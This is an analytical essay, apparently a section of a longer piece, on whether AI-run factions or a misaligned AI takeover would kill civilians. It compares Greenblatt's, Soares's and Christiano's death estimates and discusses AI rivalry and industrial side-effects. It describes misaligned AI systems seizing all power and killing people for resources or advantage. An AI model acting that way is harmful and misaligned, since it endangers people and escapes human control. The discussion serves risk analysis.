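The economic model of mass killing suggests that people are in the most danger when their work is worthless but they still have some power. Rulers would gain little or nothing by killing people who were also powerless.

A country that automates could pass through a stage in which its citizens add nothing to its income but can still vote, riot or sue for a share of it. Leaders of a human-led faction would then have an economic reason to want fewer citizens, at least outside their own circle. They could also pay those citizens off, as many oil states do.

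An AI-run faction that was firmly in control would not have to pay anyone off. The remaining economic question would be how much it would lose by leaving people alive, with enough land, clean water and a climate they could survive in. Greenblatt thinks it would mainly lose time, because the AI systems would have to expand their industry a little more carefully. He estimates the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. That would reduce the resources they could eventually reach, most of which are in space, by well under a billionth.

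Looting would matter less, because robots would steal only if someone ordered them to.

### The beliefs of leaders and the values of AI systems

Ideology could lead a human-led faction to kill civilians, much as it has led human governments to. A leader who believed that a minority was dangerous would still believe it after automating the army, and would have fewer people to persuade before acting on it. If the army's AI systems obeyed every order, they would attack the minority when he told them to, whether or not they shared his belief.

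In an AI-run faction, the equivalent of ideology would be the values its systems acquired in training. Greenblatt thinks a system could acquire goals that concern people but harm them, because people feature heavily in training data. He considers this unlikely to lead to mass death, partly because a system that reflected on its goals would probably want something less specific.

An AI system could also come to believe, perhaps wrongly, that civilians are a threat. This belief is on Leader Maynard's list, and a system could hold it without feeling hatred. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, that training on human data may build the biases of states and designers into weapons. A system that had learned to treat an ethnic group as suspicious might keep doing so when no human was left in charge.

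Values can also keep people alive after they stop being useful. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after cars replaced them. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

| Driver | What it requires | Human-led faction | AI-run faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperation and coercion | Fear of defeat or heavy losses, and an enemy who values the victims or depends on them | Persists, though losing machines is less alarming than losing soldiers | Persists against human-led enemies, but not against other AI-run factions |
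| Annexation | A wish to keep land whose inhabitants are in the way or may rebel | Persists, with or without settlers | Persists where people occupy land it wants or could help an enemy |
| Guerrilla war | Hidden fighters who depend on civilians | Persists, but surveillance makes selective violence easier | Persists as long as people can do serious damage |
| Economic gain | People whose share of income costs more than their work is worth | Strongest while people are useless but not powerless | Mostly disappears once people are powerless, apart from the cost of the land and energy they use |
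| Ideology | Leaders or AI systems who see the victims as dangerous or unwanted | Persists, with fewer people able to refuse orders | Depends on the systems' values |

### Estimates of deaths after an AI takeover

Writers on AI risk have discussed for years whether AI systems would kill people, but they usually imagine a takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humanity as a whole. Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AI systems, meaning ones that go badly against their developers' intentions, gaining effectively all power. That describes an AI-run faction that has already won, so the estimates below don't necessarily apply to a war between two governments with robot armies.

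In his post, Soares argues that an AI that took over and was completely indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use both the energy in living things and the energy in sunlight for its own purposes. This conclusion assumes complete indifference, which Soares thinks is likely because he believes that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

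The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that a takeover has roughly a 50 percent chance of causing billions of deaths, and criticized Soares for not putting numbers on his argument. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend more than that on things they barely care about. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack such a preference.

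Greenblatt made the most detailed estimate. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of the people alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at 25 percent. He separates three causes.

| Cause of death | Deaths, if AI systems take over | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
| An active wish to kill people or do something as bad | 8 percent chance of many deaths | 4 percent |
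| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | About 25 percent of people on average, if industry has not caused extinction | 5 percent, on the same condition |

Greenblatt rounds the combined chance of extinction to 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people would die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

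His figure for industrial expansion depends on two guesses. He gives an 85 percent chance that the systems would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, or would have some outside reason to do so, and a 20 percent chance that this slight concern would not be enough. Together these give a chance of about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8) that the concern exists and is enough. He lowers the remaining 30 percent to about 25 percent because some systems might care a great deal about people, or might not want to expand quickly.

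He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He also defines his terms broadly. He counts it as death when someone's mind is changed without consent so drastically that they effectively become a different person, and as extinction when everyone dies as a result of the takeover within 300 years. The percentages are guesses, though they organize his thinking and make it easier to criticize.

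A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputed the idea that an AI's slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them. The commenter argued that someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending one percent of their money on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the universe's resources could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that preferred the galaxy to the Earth's people would always choose the galaxy.

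Greenblatt answered that he was using "slight concern" differently, to mean a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources. He thinks that even most people who try to do the greatest good for the greatest number would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This is true of people, but the two disagree about whether AI systems would choose the same way. The commenter did not expect this of systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward.

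Another critic of Greenblatt expects more extreme outcomes, with either very few deaths or almost no survivors. The critic's main reason is that most people would fight back if AI systems were making the planet uninhabitable, so the systems would either lose or have to destroy the resistance. The critic also argues that hospitals, power grids and armies limit the damage in a disaster until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. As a loose analogy, most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

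The critic puts the chance of extinction or near-extinction at 29 percent and the chance that AI kills less than 1 percent of people at 63 percent, with 8 percent for everything in between. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these do not assume that a takeover happens. If one does, the critic expects about 89 percent of people to die; Greenblatt's comparable figure is 50 percent.

History only partly supports this view. Resistance has often made killing worse, as in Guatemala, but intermediate outcomes are common, as in Cambodia, where most people survived the Khmer Rouge. The critic's prediction is more plausible for an AI-run faction than the historical record suggests, because such a faction might not need workers and could probably reach more people than any human army.

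Another comment under Soares's post shows how far these estimates can move. The commenter first gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later reduced it to about 20 percent.

### Rivalry between AI systems

Christiano's comment comes closest to discussing war between factions. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI without rivals would gain almost nothing by developing a few days faster. But if two AIs were racing for the same resources, those few days could give one of them a much larger share. A system that slowed down to keep the Earth habitable might therefore lose to one that did not.

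Greenblatt makes a similar exception to his argument about slight concern. Such concern might not protect people if several AI systems were in an industrial race and could not agree on limits, and if keeping people alive would take up a substantial share of each system's resources.

Soares answered that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. He and Christiano therefore disagree mostly about how evenly matched the systems would be. The history of wars of attrition somewhat supports Christiano's worry about evenly matched rivals. But human states kill civilians in these wars mostly to put pressure on the enemy, whereas the AI systems Christiano describes would kill people because sparing them would take time and resources.

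A rivalry could also end in an agreement. AI systems might be able to check each other's promises more easily than governments can, and each might prefer a slower race to a destructive war. They could agree to keep part of the Earth habitable without either giving up much, provided at least one of them wanted this and the other could trust it not to cheat.

Research published in 2026 on war between AI-empowered states deals mainly with how such a war might start. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count missiles but have no reliable way to compare each other's AI systems, so two rivals could both expect to win. If a government believed that its rival's AI was about to improve so fast that the balance of power would shift for good, it might also attack early, for example by bombing data centres or sabotaging them with cyberattacks.

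They are not certain this would happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would lightly attack the other over an activity that looked harmless. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it was too late to stop it.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider it plausible, though speculative, that governments worn down by a long civil war would give officials' jobs to AI systems, including intelligence work and decision-making. If so, the first factions with few human staff might be weak states or rebel groups short of people, rather than rich countries. But such groups would need to get very capable AI, and the researchers do not assume that they could.

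Kempkey and colleagues leave out the people these wars would kill directly, on the grounds that historical data already give a well-established baseline. This is reasonable for the next few years, since armies still need people, but much less so for a faction that needs none, because all the data come from wars in which every side depended on human soldiers and workers.

### Deaths as a side effect of industry and fighting

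Many of the deaths in these scenarios would not be deliberate. If AI systems covered farmland with solar panels or heated the oceans, they could kill enormous numbers of people as a side effect. The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared humanity to ants in a valley that engineers, with no malice toward the ants, are about to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

Such deaths could still be foreseen, and an AI system that dug mines after predicting that they would poison a million people's water would be like the planners who bomb a railway yard surrounded by houses. Downes's definition of civilian victimization includes foreseen deaths from wartime operations but not from industry. A faction could therefore cause more deaths through its mines and power stations than through its weapons without appearing in any data set on the killing of civilians.

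The difference also affects what people could do to survive. People attacked to coerce their government can hope it will surrender, and villagers attacked for supporting guerrillas can sometimes change sides. Neither surrendering nor changing sides would help people dying because a factory needed their river. They would have to persuade the faction to build elsewhere, pay it to do so, or be powerful enough to make it stop.

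Fighting between automated armies could kill many bystanders too. Data centres use the same power grids as homes and hospitals, so an enemy trying to shut down an AI system might black out a city in winter. If the enemy knew the blackout would kill thousands of people, Downes would count it as victimization, even if the computers were the only target.

Nuclear war is the worst case. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and tempt states to let AI systems decide when to launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand". A state that feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack might build something similar, and a false alarm could then kill millions of people whom no one had decided to attack.

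Automation could also reduce accidental deaths. Gartzke notes that machines can fight in places where few people live, and that destroying a robot kills nobody. Two factions fighting over mines in a desert or satellites in orbit might kill hardly anyone. But people tend to live near ports, rivers and power stations, which are also useful to machines, so many of the places worth fighting over would have people in them.
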